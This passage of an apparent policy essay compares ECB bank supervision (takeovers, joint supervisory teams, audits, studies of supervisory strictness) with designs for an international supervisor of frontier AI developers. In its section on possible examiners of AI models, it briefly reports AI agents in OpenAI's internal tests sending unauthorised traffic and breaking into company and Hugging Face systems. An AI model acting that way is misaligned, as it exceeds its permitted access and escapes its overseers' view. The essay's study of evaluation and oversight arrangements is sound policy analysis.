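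A takeover is also a poor remedy for general weakness in a national authority, because it transfers the supervision of particular banks without changing how the authority supervises the rest. If an authority were careless with 300 small banks, the ECB would have to take over many of them or leave most of the problem unsolved. General instructions and guidelines suit that case better, which may partly explain why the ECB has not taken over more banks.

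PNB Banka's history slightly favours the explanation based on cost. The ECB sat in the joint crisis group and knew that the Latvian supervisor kept extending deadlines, yet it took over supervision only after that supervisor asked it to. But this is one case, and the ECB may reasonably have thought that the group was enough until the arbitrators intervened.

The ECB's confidential files could answer this question better than a count of takeovers. If the threat of a takeover works, the files should contain cases in which the ECB raised that possibility and the national authority changed course within weeks. If the power is too burdensome to use, they should contain staff proposals for takeovers that senior officials dropped, or long-standing breaches that the ECB criticised repeatedly while the national authority did little.

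Another test would be to examine every less significant bank that failed under national supervision. An auditor could establish when the ECB first learned of the serious breach, what it asked the national supervisor to do and whether the supervisor did it. If the ECB asked soon after learning of the breach and the supervisor then acted, that would be evidence that the takeover power works as a deterrent. Delays of several years would suggest that the ECB was reluctant to act. The comparison should include weak banks that survived, because failures alone would leave out the cases in which a warning worked.

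Whether deterrence or political cost explains the record matters more for AI than for banking, because a state that is home to a leading developer would probably resist a takeover, whereas Latvia asked for one. If deterrence explains it, an international supervisor could hold the same power in reserve and expect some benefit. If political cost does, the supervisor would hesitate just when a home state was protecting a favoured company, and the agreement would need to make takeovers automatic unless members voted to stop them. The ECB already makes its own decisions in a similar way. Its inspection of PNB Banka went ahead because its Governing Council did not object to the Supervisory Board's draft.

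### A developer six months from the top group

Suppose a developer with 60 employees has trained only modest models. On 1 January it signs a contract for enough computers to train a model that its founders expect to match the leading group's. Training runs from 1 February to 30 April, and the company plans to release the model on 1 July.

Suppose also that the home authority asks for a takeover on the day the company signs, and that the international supervisor moves as fast as the ECB did with PNB Banka. Counting the days from the Latvian request gives the following timetable.

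| Date | The developer | The international supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Signs the contract | Receives the request |
| 1 February | Starts training | Decides to inspect |
| 12 March | Is training | Notifies the company of the takeover |
| 22 March | Is training | Starts the inspection |
| 15 April | Is training | Begins direct supervision |
| 30 April | Finishes training, starts final tests | Is still inspecting |
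| 1 July | Releases the model | Is still inspecting |
| 23 August | Has had the model on the market for over seven weeks | Finishes the inspection |

Direct supervision would begin only two weeks before training ended, even with a request on the first possible day. If the home authority waited until training started, direct supervision would begin on 16 May, after the run had finished. If it waited until training ended, the date would be 12 August, six weeks after release. The ordinary annual review would be even slower.

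A takeover after training comes too late to prevent the theft of a finished model that the company guarded badly, and staff may already have used the model for their own research. It may be in time to control a release if the company keeps the model on its own servers. The ECB used direct supervision in this way while Revolut was under the takeover power. It curbed Revolut's launches of new products in 2025 because of weaknesses in how the company approved them, according to *ECB Curbed Fast-Growing Revolut's Product Launches In 2025* (Burroughes, 2026). If the developer intends to publish the model's weights, the takeover has to come before publication, with enough time left for testing.

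The supervisor would therefore need to know, by the time the company signs the contract, how much compute the run will use, when it will start, how the company's training methods compare with those of the leaders, how the company will protect the weights, and whether it plans to publish them. Results from the smaller trial models that developers usually train first would also help. A home authority can collect all this, but it may not want to share it if doing so means losing the company to another supervisor.

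Banking law allows a faster takeover than the one in the PNB Banka case. Article 69 of the Framework Regulation, which covers takeovers on the ECB's own initiative, sets no minimum period for consulting the national authority. For withdrawing a licence, the same regulation requires the ECB to consult at least 25 working days in advance, or five in urgent cases. If an AI agreement adopted the five-day minimum for takeovers and let direct supervision begin on the day of the decision, a supervisor that learned of the run only on 1 February would still have about 11 weeks of training left to supervise.

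The list of factors would need changes too. A planned training run that uses close to the leading developers' compute could replace closeness to a size threshold. Computing time that a government gives a developer is roughly equivalent to indirect rescue aid, since a state that has funded a model has a reason to go easy on its developer. The agreement should also add the condition of the firm itself, which Article 67 leaves out, so that poor security or alarming test results could justify a takeover even if the home authority had broken no rule.

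Acting this early means relying on forecasts, and some would be wrong. The supervisor might take over five small developers in a year and find that only two reached the top group. It could then return the other three to their home authorities, as the ECB may do once a takeover is no longer necessary, but they would already have had several months of closer supervision. That would be a burden for a company with 60 employees, which may have nobody to spare for inspectors. But it would be temporary, and dangerous weights cannot be withdrawn once they are published.

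### Balance sheets and capabilities

Banks usually approach the ECB's thresholds slowly. A bank with €25 billion in assets that grows by 10% a year passes €30 billion in its second year, and its regular reports show the growth as it happens. Sudden increases come mostly from mergers and relocations, which banks plan months ahead and discuss with their supervisors. The ECB based ten of its first 11 takeovers on plans it already knew about.

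A large training run is more like a merger than ordinary growth. The company has to raise money, reserve computers and choose a starting date, so a duty to give notice could work. The supervisor would then know when to expect a jump in ability, but not how large it would be. The ECB can estimate the size of a merged bank by adding two balance sheets, whereas there is no similar way to calculate a model's abilities in advance. Trial models help developers predict how well the full model will predict text, but they are a much less reliable guide to whether it will be able to break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon.

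A model can become more capable without a large training run. Its developer can give it better tools or more computing time for each answer, or train it further on the outputs of a stronger model. None of these steps needs a contract large enough to attract notice, and the developer may not know what it has built until it tests the result. A duty to report planned training runs would miss these gains. The home authority would have to keep testing models after their release and report sharp improvements at once, and even then the takeover would come after the model had become more capable.

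## Where the central supervisor gets its staff and information

The ECB makes the decisions about significant banks, but it employs only some of the people who inspect them. The rest work for the national authorities that supervised the same banks before 2014. When the ECB takes over a bank, many of the officials who examined it before may therefore continue to do so.

### Joint supervisory teams

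Each significant banking group has a joint supervisory team. Its coordinator, who leads the team, works for the ECB and normally comes from a different country than the bank. The other members are ECB staff and officials from the national authorities of the states where the group has banks. Those authorities choose, employ and pay their own members, and a sub-coordinator in each authority helps to direct them. Under the Framework Regulation, the coordinator's instructions override a sub-coordinator's and the ECB can ask an authority to change its appointments, but the coordinator has no say over national members' pay or careers.

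The joint team does the off-site work. Separate teams carry out on-site inspections, and the ECB appoints their heads and members from its own staff or from national authorities. What an inspector finds becomes a binding order in five steps:

1. The inspectors write a draft report, and the bank comments on it before the head of the inspection finishes it.
2. The joint supervisory team decides how to respond. It can send the bank recommendations or draft a binding decision.
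3. A binding draft goes to the Supervisory Board, which consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four representatives of the ECB and one representative of each participating state's national authority.
4. The bank normally has two weeks to comment in writing on what the ECB intends to order.
5. The ECB's Governing Council has up to ten working days to object. If it does not, the draft becomes the ECB's decision.

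The ECB issues the order, although national officials may have gathered the facts and the head of their authority may have voted on the draft. A bank that disagrees with the order has to sue in the EU courts.

The 163 on-site inspections and 77 model investigations that began in 2025 amount to more than two for each significant group. The ECB started in 2014 with plans for about 1,000 supervisory staff of its own, and the banks pay for them. Each year it divides the cost of its supervision among the banks according to their size and risk. That cost rose from about €400 million in 2016 to more than €600 million in 2023. Significant banks pay over 90% of it, or roughly €5 million for an average group. National authorities can also charge their own fees.

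### The 2016 audit

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, examined this arrangement in 2016, two years after supervision had moved to the ECB. It found that ECB staff led only 12% of on-site inspections of significant banks, and that 92% of the inspectors came from national authorities.

The ECB had good reasons to rely on national inspectors. They speak a bank's language, know the local law and remember what the bank promised last time, and the ECB could not have trained replacements within two years. But if a national authority had been lenient with a bank before 2014, its inspectors might be slow to report a problem they had previously missed.

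The auditors asked the ECB to put substantially more of its own staff on inspections. Since then it has promoted mixed and cross-border inspections, in which the head or some of the inspectors come from outside the bank's home authority. This makes inspectors less likely to judge their own office's earlier work, although national authorities still employ most of them. The auditors audited the SSM again in 2023, mainly to examine whether the ECB was too lenient about bad loans.

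### When local supervisors stop looking

In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017) model how a central supervisor's dependence on local staff affects the effort those staff put in. The central supervisor makes every decision but has to rely on a local supervisor for information. The three economists expected the SSM to depend heavily on national authorities for on-site information, at least for a long transition.

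In the model, a bank chooses how safe its investments are, and safer investments pay less. If the bank fails, its shareholders lose only the capital they put in, while a deposit insurer repays the depositors. A bank with little capital therefore takes more risk than is good for society.

The local supervisor chooses its effort, *e*, which is the chance that it discovers how risky a bank is and how much capital it has. Effort costs *e*²/2, so each further increase costs more than the last. A supervisor that finds too much risk can intervene and impose a safer portfolio, but intervention also has a cost, *C*, which may include damage to the supervisor's reputation or the country's loss of a national champion.

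Because of that cost, *C*, a supervisor tolerates some excess risk. It intervenes only when the chance that the bank's investments pay off is more than √(2*C*/*c*) below the supervisor's preferred level, where *c* measures how quickly returns fall as a bank takes less risk. If *c* is 4 and the local supervisor's cost is 0.08, it accepts a shortfall of 20 percentage points. A central supervisor with a cost of 0.02, perhaps because it cares less about national champions, accepts only 10 percentage points.

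Under centralisation the local supervisor still inspects the banks and passes on what it finds, and the central supervisor applies its own stricter standard. Some banks now find the standard too expensive to meet and take more risk instead, hoping not to be caught. That gives the local supervisor more reason to inspect, because some banks that used to meet its own standard no longer do. But if the central standard is much stricter, inspections will also lead the central supervisor to act against banks that the local supervisor would have left alone, which is a loss from the local point of view.

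With costs of this form, the best level of effort equals the average gain per bank from finding out how risky it is. The next table uses invented numbers for a local supervisor with 100 banks. The supervisor gains 1 from finding a very risky bank, 0.5 from finding a moderately risky one, and −0.6 from finding one that only the central supervisor objects to. Banks that meet the standard count as zero.

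| Who decides | Very risky banks | Moderately risky banks | Banks only the centre objects to | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The local supervisor | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| A slightly stricter centre | 20 | 10 | 0 | 25% |
| A much stricter centre | 20 | 20 | 40 | 6% |

In the last row, the gains are 20 + 10 and the losses are 24, which leaves a net gain of 6 for 100 banks. If the local supervisor lost 0.75 from each unwelcome discovery instead of 0.6, the gains and losses would cancel out and the supervisor would stop looking. Banks would then have no reason to meet the strict standard, because nobody would check.

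Carletti and colleagues prove that when the central and local supervisors differ only a little, centralising raises local effort and makes banks safer on average, both before and after any intervention. When they differ a lot, local supervisors may make no effort, and banks may be riskier than under purely local supervision. In between, the result depends on whether the tighter standard makes up for the lost information. An early version of the paper, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), stressed that information might get worse, and the finding that effort can also rise is easy to miss.

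The model leaves out some ways the central supervisor could protect itself, such as sending its own inspectors, which the ECB can do. Carletti and colleagues mention this, along with teams drawn from several countries and the threat of taking over a bank, as ways to discipline local supervisors. They say ECB officials head the multinational teams at the largest banks, although the auditors' 12% suggests that this was uncommon among significant banks as a whole. The model also assumes that local supervisors truthfully report everything they find, whereas real ones could delay a report or tone it down.

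### Three possible examiners of an AI model

A frontier AI developer's own staff know its models best, and any supervisor would need their records and help, but they are less suited to judging the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in the company's internal tests were sending unauthorised network traffic. Despite having full access, the engineers understood what the traffic meant only after an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes.

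Government institutes that test AI models are the nearest equivalent to national bank supervisors. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, some before release, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. Both employ specialists and can work with their countries' intelligence agencies. But many states have no such institute, and the existing ones may not be able to stop a release.

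The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticised a proposed US framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. The institute thought that a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

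A deadline of this kind would make the problem in the banking model worse. Suppose an American institute tests a model and an international supervisor decides whether the company may release it. If the institute regards the company as a national asset, it might be reluctant to report a bad result that could delay its own country's progress by months. Without falsifying anything, it could run fewer tests or start them late, and the company could release the model once the deadline passed. The international supervisor would see only a short report with no serious findings, and it could not tell whether the model was safe or the institute had barely tested it.

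The central AI supervisor and a national one would probably differ more in their priorities than the ECB and a national bank supervisor do. Euro area governments had at least agreed that weak banks were a common problem. A state that hosts a leading AI developer may think that slowing it down is worse than the risk it poses.

An international supervisor could examine the models itself, which would be the surest remedy if home institutes were badly biased. It could also borrow national staff and put someone from another country in charge of each team, as the ECB does with its coordinators. Repeating an assessment is easier in AI than in banking because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a bank's loans and customers change between inspections. The international supervisor could pick a few national assessments at random each year, rerun the tests on the same copies, and compare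 the results. An institute that had overlooked something obvious would have to explain why. But this checks only the tests that an institute chose to run, so the supervisor would also need to add some of its own.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Some AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators access while governments discuss who should examine them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*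 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step.

The first agreement, later that month, was with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself pays Accenture, although it said in the same announcement that pooled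 or government money would be better.

In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic kept the right to have certain sensitive findings removed.

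METR's first results show how much that right matters. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, and METR was allowed to disclose the removal, but outside readers still have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

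In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but disagreed on one point because it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could publish this view, whereas a joint supervisory team that reached a similar conclusion about a bank could draft a decision telling the bank what to do.

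The same difference underlies Rosenbacke and colleagues' objection that evaluators of this kind have no independent pay, escalating steps or power to act. They argue that an evaluator without these is only an auditor, and that audits take place after the training run.

The last remark is a little unfair, since Anthropic says its evaluators will watch models during training. The rest of the objection holds, although the point about pay needs to be more exact. Euro area banks also pay for their own supervision, through fees to the ECB. But the law requires them to pay, the ECB sets the amount, and a bank that dislikes its supervisors cannot hire others, whereas Anthropic can decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

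Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the companies pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. An evaluator's concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to its board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

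They think the companies could agree to all this by contract, without waiting for a law. They also admit that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. A treaty would make that harder, at least if the company could not find a state outside it. By November Amodei was also seeking legislation. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation on frontier AI.

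### Model weights and classified findings

A bank examiner who leaks a file can embarrass the bank and hurt its customers, but an examiner who steals a model's weights takes the product itself, and their government could run it without paying for the training. Anthropic counts weights among the valuable targets for well-resourced state attackers, and wants developers to guard against threats from inside the company as well as outside. Every foreign examiner with full access would be a possible insider threat.

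The simplest precaution is for examiners to test the model on the company's premises and computers, as METR's staff do, and take away only their results. This limits theft, but it lets the company see which tests they run and perhaps prepare for them. The supervisor could reduce that problem by bringing its own tests and keeping some secret until the day of the examination.

The developer's home state would probably also insist on vetting the examiners. Nuclear inspection has the same problem, because states can refuse particular inspectors. If the home state refused examiners freely, it could turn away the most capable ones and leave the work to those it expected to be lenient. The agreement would need to limit refusals, for example by letting the supervisor suspend approval of new models from a state that had refused too many examiners.

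Test results can also be dangerous. If a test shows that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the details are partial instructions for making one, and the home government may classify them. Its institute could then tell the international supervisor only whether the model had passed or failed. Much like METR's readers, the supervisor would have a conclusion but little of the evidence, and the conclusion would come from a government with an interest in the result.

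A home state's report that its own company passed a test would be harder to rely on than a report that it failed. The state has little reason to invent a failure, so the supervisor could act on one without seeing much of the evidence. To check a pass, the supervisor could ask a small group of cleared specialists from several states to repeat the most sensitive tests on site and report only whether they agree with the result. States that do not share secrets with each other would find it hard to choose that group. The company would also need some way to challenge a decision based on secret evidence, perhaps before judges with security clearance.

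### Competition for experts

The ECB could borrow inspectors in 2014 because national authorities had employed them for decades. An international AI supervisor would have no similar pool of staff to borrow from. The few institutes that employ AI specialists who could do this work are mostly in states with an interest in how the leading companies fare. If the supervisor relied on borrowed staff, it might end up with a figure close to the auditors' 92%, with most of its examiners coming from one or two home states.

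The supervisor could hire its own staff, but the companies want the same people and can pay them more. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on building up evaluation, roughly half of what the ECB charges all euro area banks for supervision. An AI supervisor would be smaller than the ECB's banking arm because it would cover perhaps ten companies instead of 112 banking groups. Twenty examiners for each company would make 200, still more than five times the 36 people in the European Commission's model evaluation unit.

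Many recruits would come from the companies and hope to return to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an examiner can join a company's payroll, but such rules make the job less attractive to people who already earn less than they could elsewhere. A fee on the companies, like the ECB's, would let the supervisor pay closer to market salaries without asking governments for money each year. States with no AI developer would also find it easier to join if it cost them nothing.

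## Whether a central supervisor is stricter than a national one

The case for the SSM, like the case for an international AI supervisor, rests partly on the claim that a central supervisor is stricter than national ones. Economists have tested this claim using bank loan records from before and after 2014, and most of their results support it. But the European Court of Auditors, which had access to the ECB's files, concluded in 2023 that the ECB was too lenient with some of the riskiest banks.

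### Measuring strictness

Researchers can observe strictness in at least four ways, and each of them can mislead.

| Measure | Sign of a stricter supervisor | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capital demanded | Banks must hold more capital against the same loan | Capital rules for large banks tightened in the same years |
| Risky lending | Banks lend less to firms that are behind on their payments | A bank may cut such lending on its own initiative |
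| Recognition of bad loans | Banks admit losses early and set money aside for them | A low figure can mean good loans or hidden losses |
| Speed of escalation | The supervisor moves from advice to binding orders within months | The number of orders also depends on how badly banks behave |

Economists compare the change at banks that moved to the ECB with the change at banks that stayed under national supervisors, a method called difference-in-differences. They need the second group because the economy and the rules were changing for every bank. In one German sample, the average risk weight (the percentage of a loan that counts when a bank calculates its capital requirement) rose by 5.7 points at banks that moved and fell by 1.2 points at the others, so the estimated effect is 6.9 points. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

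### Two banks with the same borrower

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, followed 43 German banks from 2008 to 2017 through the country's credit register, which records banks' loans and their own estimates of the risk. All 43 used internal models, which supervisors have to approve. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of them in November 2014, and the German authorities kept the other 14. Many firms borrowed from banks in both groups. Bad news about a firm should affect the estimates of all its lenders, so if a gap opened between the two groups' estimates after the change of supervisor, that change was the most likely cause.

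For loans to the same firm, risk weights at the banks under the ECB rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those at the other banks, and their estimates of the firm's chance of default rose by 4.1%. Actual loss rates did not change noticeably, so these banks had to hold more capital against the same risk. For example, a bank that must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets needs €500,000 of capital for a €10 million loan at a risk weight of 50%, and €571,000 at a risk weight of 57.1%.

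The German supervisors seem to have favoured their largest banks. Before the SSM, the banks that later moved to ECB supervision reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same firm, even though their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 points higher. After the move the difference disappeared. Haselmann and colleagues found no similar favour towards banks with heavy losses. They infer that the favouritism came less from a wish to protect the local economy than from the influence of large banks, which can lobby harder and offer supervisors better jobs.

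They also compared medium-sized banks that had all moved to the ECB. A bank with a subsidiary in another euro area state has a smaller share of German officials on its joint supervisory team. Risk weights at these banks rose by 2.2 points more than at similar banks without such a subsidiary. This supports the idea that distance from home makes supervisors stricter, but the effect looks too large for team composition to explain. The share of German officials differed by only about three percentage points. At that rate, replacing half of a team with officials from other countries would raise risk weights by more than 30 points, several times the whole effect of the SSM. The banks with such subsidiaries probably differed in some other way too.

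The ECB's stricter supervision got banks to report higher risk, but it also made their risk estimates less informative. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well each group's models separated borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for the banks under German supervision and fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the larger banks under the ECB. The spread of the ECB-supervised banks' risk estimates also narrowed by 6% relative to the nationally supervised banks.

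Risky business also moved from the banks under the ECB to smaller banks. The banks under the ECB cut their lending to a given firm by about 10% relative to other banks, and they cut lending to risky firms the most. Smaller banks took on more of those borrowers, along with almost all the risky corporate bonds that German banks held. Firms that had depended on the larger banks ended up with lower sales, investment and employment. The shift may have made the system safer because a small bank is easier to close than a large one, but small banks also tend to have weaker risk management.

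### Evidence from 15 credit registers

Germany might be unusual. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 15 European credit registers, with more than 280 million records covering June 2012 to December 2017. Several countries had to be dropped because of gaps and errors. Three of the four economists worked for the ECB. The paper measures a borrower's quality by the share of its debt that was at least 90 days overdue.

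After the move, banks under the ECB reduced their credit to low-quality firms. For a firm one standard deviation worse than another, the reduction was about 8% in Italy, Spain and Portugal and about 5% in the other countries. The same banks lent 11% to 15% more to firms with nothing overdue, and the change did not reduce lending to more productive industries. This pattern looks more like a reduction in forbearance than a general cut in lending. A bank can avoid admitting a loss by lending a failing firm enough to keep up its payments, and a lenient supervisor may allow this.

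The result is less secure outside Italy, Spain and Portugal. When Altavilla and colleagues compared only banks that lent to the same firm in the same half-year, the effect remained in those three countries but disappeared in the other group, which included Germany. Haselmann and colleagues found a cut in risky lending in Germany, but they measured risk using the banks' own estimates of how likely firms were to default, which can rise long before a firm misses a payment.

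The two studies also differ on whether risky lending moved to smaller banks. Altavilla and colleagues found that risky firms that relied on banks under the ECB received less credit in total, so nationally supervised banks had not filled the gap. The findings may differ because Germany has many smaller banks that can take on business larger ones give up, while most other countries have fewer of them.

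To find out why the ECB was stricter, Altavilla and colleagues tested two features of each country: how risky investors thought its government's debt was, and how the World Bank rated its public institutions. Only the quality of institutions mattered. Where it was one standard deviation lower, ECB supervision reduced credit to risky firms by a further 13%. The effect was also much larger at very big banks, such as those with more than €500 billion in assets, but no larger at banks that were merely the biggest in a small country. They took this as evidence against the idea that locally powerful banks had captured their supervisors, the explanation Haselmann and colleagues prefer. In an earlier version of the paper, published by the ECB, they instead attributed the strictness to the ECB's larger and better qualified staff. The evidence that the ECB was stricter is therefore better than the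 evidence about why.

### Banks just below the size limit

A bank with €29 billion in assets and one with €31 billion are likely to have similar customers, managers and risks, but usually only the larger one answers directly to the ECB. Comparing such banks is the closest the SSM offers to an experiment. Altavilla and colleagues compared the three smallest banks under the ECB with the three largest under national supervision in each country, and found the same reduction in risky lending, though again only in the southern countries. Boucinha (2024) kept this comparison in a later version of the study. Altavilla and colleagues also applied the ECB's criteria to banks in Romania and the Czech Republic, which were outside the SSM, and found no comparable change.

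Haselmann and colleagues ran similar checks in the German study. The rise in risk weights remained when they kept only banks with less than €50 billion in assets. They also compared banks above and below €15 billion among those that stayed under national supervision. If something other than the supervisor had been raising risk weights at larger banks, risk weights should also have risen at the banks above €15 billion, but they did not.

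These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the supervisor, because the banks also differ in size. The three largest nationally supervised banks in a country may still be far smaller than the smallest ones under the ECB. Across the whole German sample, the average bank had €205 billion in assets under the ECB and €24 billion under national supervision. A bank that holds its assets down to avoid the ECB may also differ in other ways from one that does not.

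The reform also affected the comparison group, because ECB oversight has pushed national authorities towards common methods. If that made them stricter, the studies understate the SSM's total effect, since they measure only the additional effect of direct supervision.

### The 2014 balance-sheet review

Most of the banks that moved to the ECB had also just gone through an examination that nationally supervised banks had not. Before the ECB took over, it and the national authorities reviewed more than 800 loan portfolios with over 119,000 borrowers and about 170,000 items of collateral. They corrected the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion, of which €42.9 billion concerned loans against which banks had set aside too little. A bank that became cautious in late 2014 might have been reacting to this review rather than to its new supervisor.

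Banks began to react even earlier. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe*, compared 103 banks that expected to come under the ECB with 233 that did not, using annual accounts from 2011 to 2014. In 2013 and 2014, loan growth at the first group was about 5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Their ratio of equity to assets, which averaged just under 10% across the sample, rose by 0.7 percentage points because they lent less; they did not raise more new capital than other banks. The two groups' lending had grown in parallel before 2013, and large banks in European countries outside the euro area made no such cuts.

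Fiordelisi and colleagues examined whether the banks feared a bad result in the review or stricter supervision by the ECB. If they feared only the review, the best-capitalised banks should have had no reason to lend less. Those banks cut their lending by about as much as the average, so Fiordelisi and colleagues concluded that banks expected the ECB to be stricter in the long run.

Fiordelisi and colleagues also found that the banks about to come under ECB supervision slowed the growth of the money they set aside for bad loans, by between 14% and 19%. They take this as a sign that the banks were lending to safer customers. But the 2014 review found that banks had set aside tens of billions of euros too little, so some of them may instead have been late in admitting losses.

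Nobody has fully separated the effect of the review from that of the SSM. Fiordelisi and colleagues think trying to do so would be conceptually mistaken, because the review was the ECB's first act as a supervisor. Altavilla and colleagues found that risky lending fell only from the second half of 2014, when the SSM began work. But their data are half-yearly and the review's results came out that October, so their timing test cannot separate the two effects. Haselmann and colleagues excluded the period between the announcement and the start of the SSM and still found higher risk weights. That rules out a temporary reaction, but not a lasting change caused by the review.

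If a single thorough examination produced most of the SSM's effect, states could carry out a similar one together without giving up any authority.

Capital rules are a smaller difficulty. The stricter international standards that followed the 2008 crisis came into force in stages during the same years, with additional requirements for the largest banks. They could explain part of the fall in lending, since a bank can meet a higher requirement by lending less. They do not explain the German risk weights well, because a bank under pressure to hold more capital has a reason to report lower risk weights, not higher ones.

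### What the auditors found

*EU supervision of banks' credit risk* (European Court of Auditors, 2023) examined how the ECB had treated ten banks with bad-loan problems in its 2021 review. The auditors thought the ECB's analysis of these banks' credit risk was generally good, but criticised how it used that analysis.

The ECB gives each bank an overall score from 1 to 4, with higher scores for riskier banks, and each score corresponds to a range of possible extra capital requirements. In theory, a riskier bank therefore has to hold more capital. But the ECB placed the highest-risk banks at the bottom of their ranges, according to the auditors' press release, *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023). In an interview with Bufacchi (2023), the auditors added that some of these banks were below their range. Suppose a safer bank's range is 1% to 2% and a riskier bank's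 is 2% to 3%. If the ECB sets 1.9% for the first and 2% for the second, the riskier bank's requirement is only 0.1 percentage points higher.

At some banks, the ECB also did not move to tougher measures even though credit risk had long been high and controls had stayed weak. The whole review took 13 months, and banks received their final decisions only in February 2022, so a decision might no longer match the bank's condition. The auditors attributed the delay mainly to long discussions with the banks and a slow approval process.

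They also criticized how the ECB dealt with old bad loans. In 2018 it told banks that it would demand extra capital from those that had not dealt with such loans or set aside enough for them. It gave banks several years to do this, allowed more time to those with the most bad loans, and let each bank choose the method that suited it best. Some banks still delayed dealing with the loans. The ECB had often complained that banks did not take bad debts seriously enough, but Reuters' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) noted that the audit suggested the problem went beyond the banks.

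### The ECB's reply and its reforms

The ECB (2023) denied treating banks unequally. It wrote that banks in the same situation received the same treatment, that a bank with more bad loans needed more time to deal with them, and that forcing banks to act too quickly would have hurt the wider economy. The ECB also argued that extra capital need not rise with every increase in risk, because an order to repair a bank's controls may work better.

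The best evidence was the fall in bad loans, which stood at €866 billion when the ECB published its guidance in early 2017 and were 48% lower by the end of 2020. By then the total shortfall that banks still had to cover was only 0.2% of their risk-weighted assets. Most banks with a shortfall closed it themselves to avoid a higher capital requirement, although the requirement would have tied up less capital.

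This shows that the threat of extra capital influenced banks, but not how much of the fall the ECB caused. The auditors named other causes, including better economic conditions and the sale of old loans to investors. Testing the ECB's strictness would require a comparison with nationally supervised banks, which the ECB did not offer.

The ECB accepted most of the recommendations, including those for a shorter review and better use of its powers to make banks manage their risks. It rejected one about how it sets its supervision budget. It had already reviewed its method for assessing the level of credit risk, and it promised a new method for assessing banks' controls in time for the 2024 review.

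The credit rating agency Scope Ratings describes the larger reforms that followed. Starting with the 2025 review, supervisors are to spread their assessments over several years and reach decisions faster, and from 2026 they are to use a simpler method to set extra capital. Banks that fail to correct a weakness are to face increasingly severe steps, up to binding orders and repeated fines. Reporting on its 2025 review, the ECB (2025) wrote that it had used binding measures against severe weaknesses that inspectors had found.

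Simplification could also weaken supervision. If a team examines credit risk closely one year and technology the next, a problem in either area may go unnoticed for longer. The auditors had already found that the ECB's method gave no assurance that extra capital covered each bank's individual risks, and a simpler method might make that worse. But a review that takes 13 months is partly out of date when it ends, and staff who spend less time on paperwork can spend more on enforcement. The ECB could show which effect is stronger by publishing how many weaknesses remain past their deadline and how many of those lead to a binding order or a fine. If overdue weaknesses increased as reviews became shorter, the reform would have made supervision more lenient.

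### Two standards of comparison

The audit is consistent with the economists' findings, because the economists compared the ECB with national authorities and the auditors compared it with its own rules and powers. Suppose a bank's risks justify extra capital of 3%, its national authority would have demanded 1% and the ECB demands 2%. An economist would find the ECB twice as strict as the national authority, while an auditor would find that it demands a third less than the risks justify. The studies also end in 2017 at the latest, whereas the audit covers 2021, by which time the ECB might have become more lenient or more cautious about the economy.

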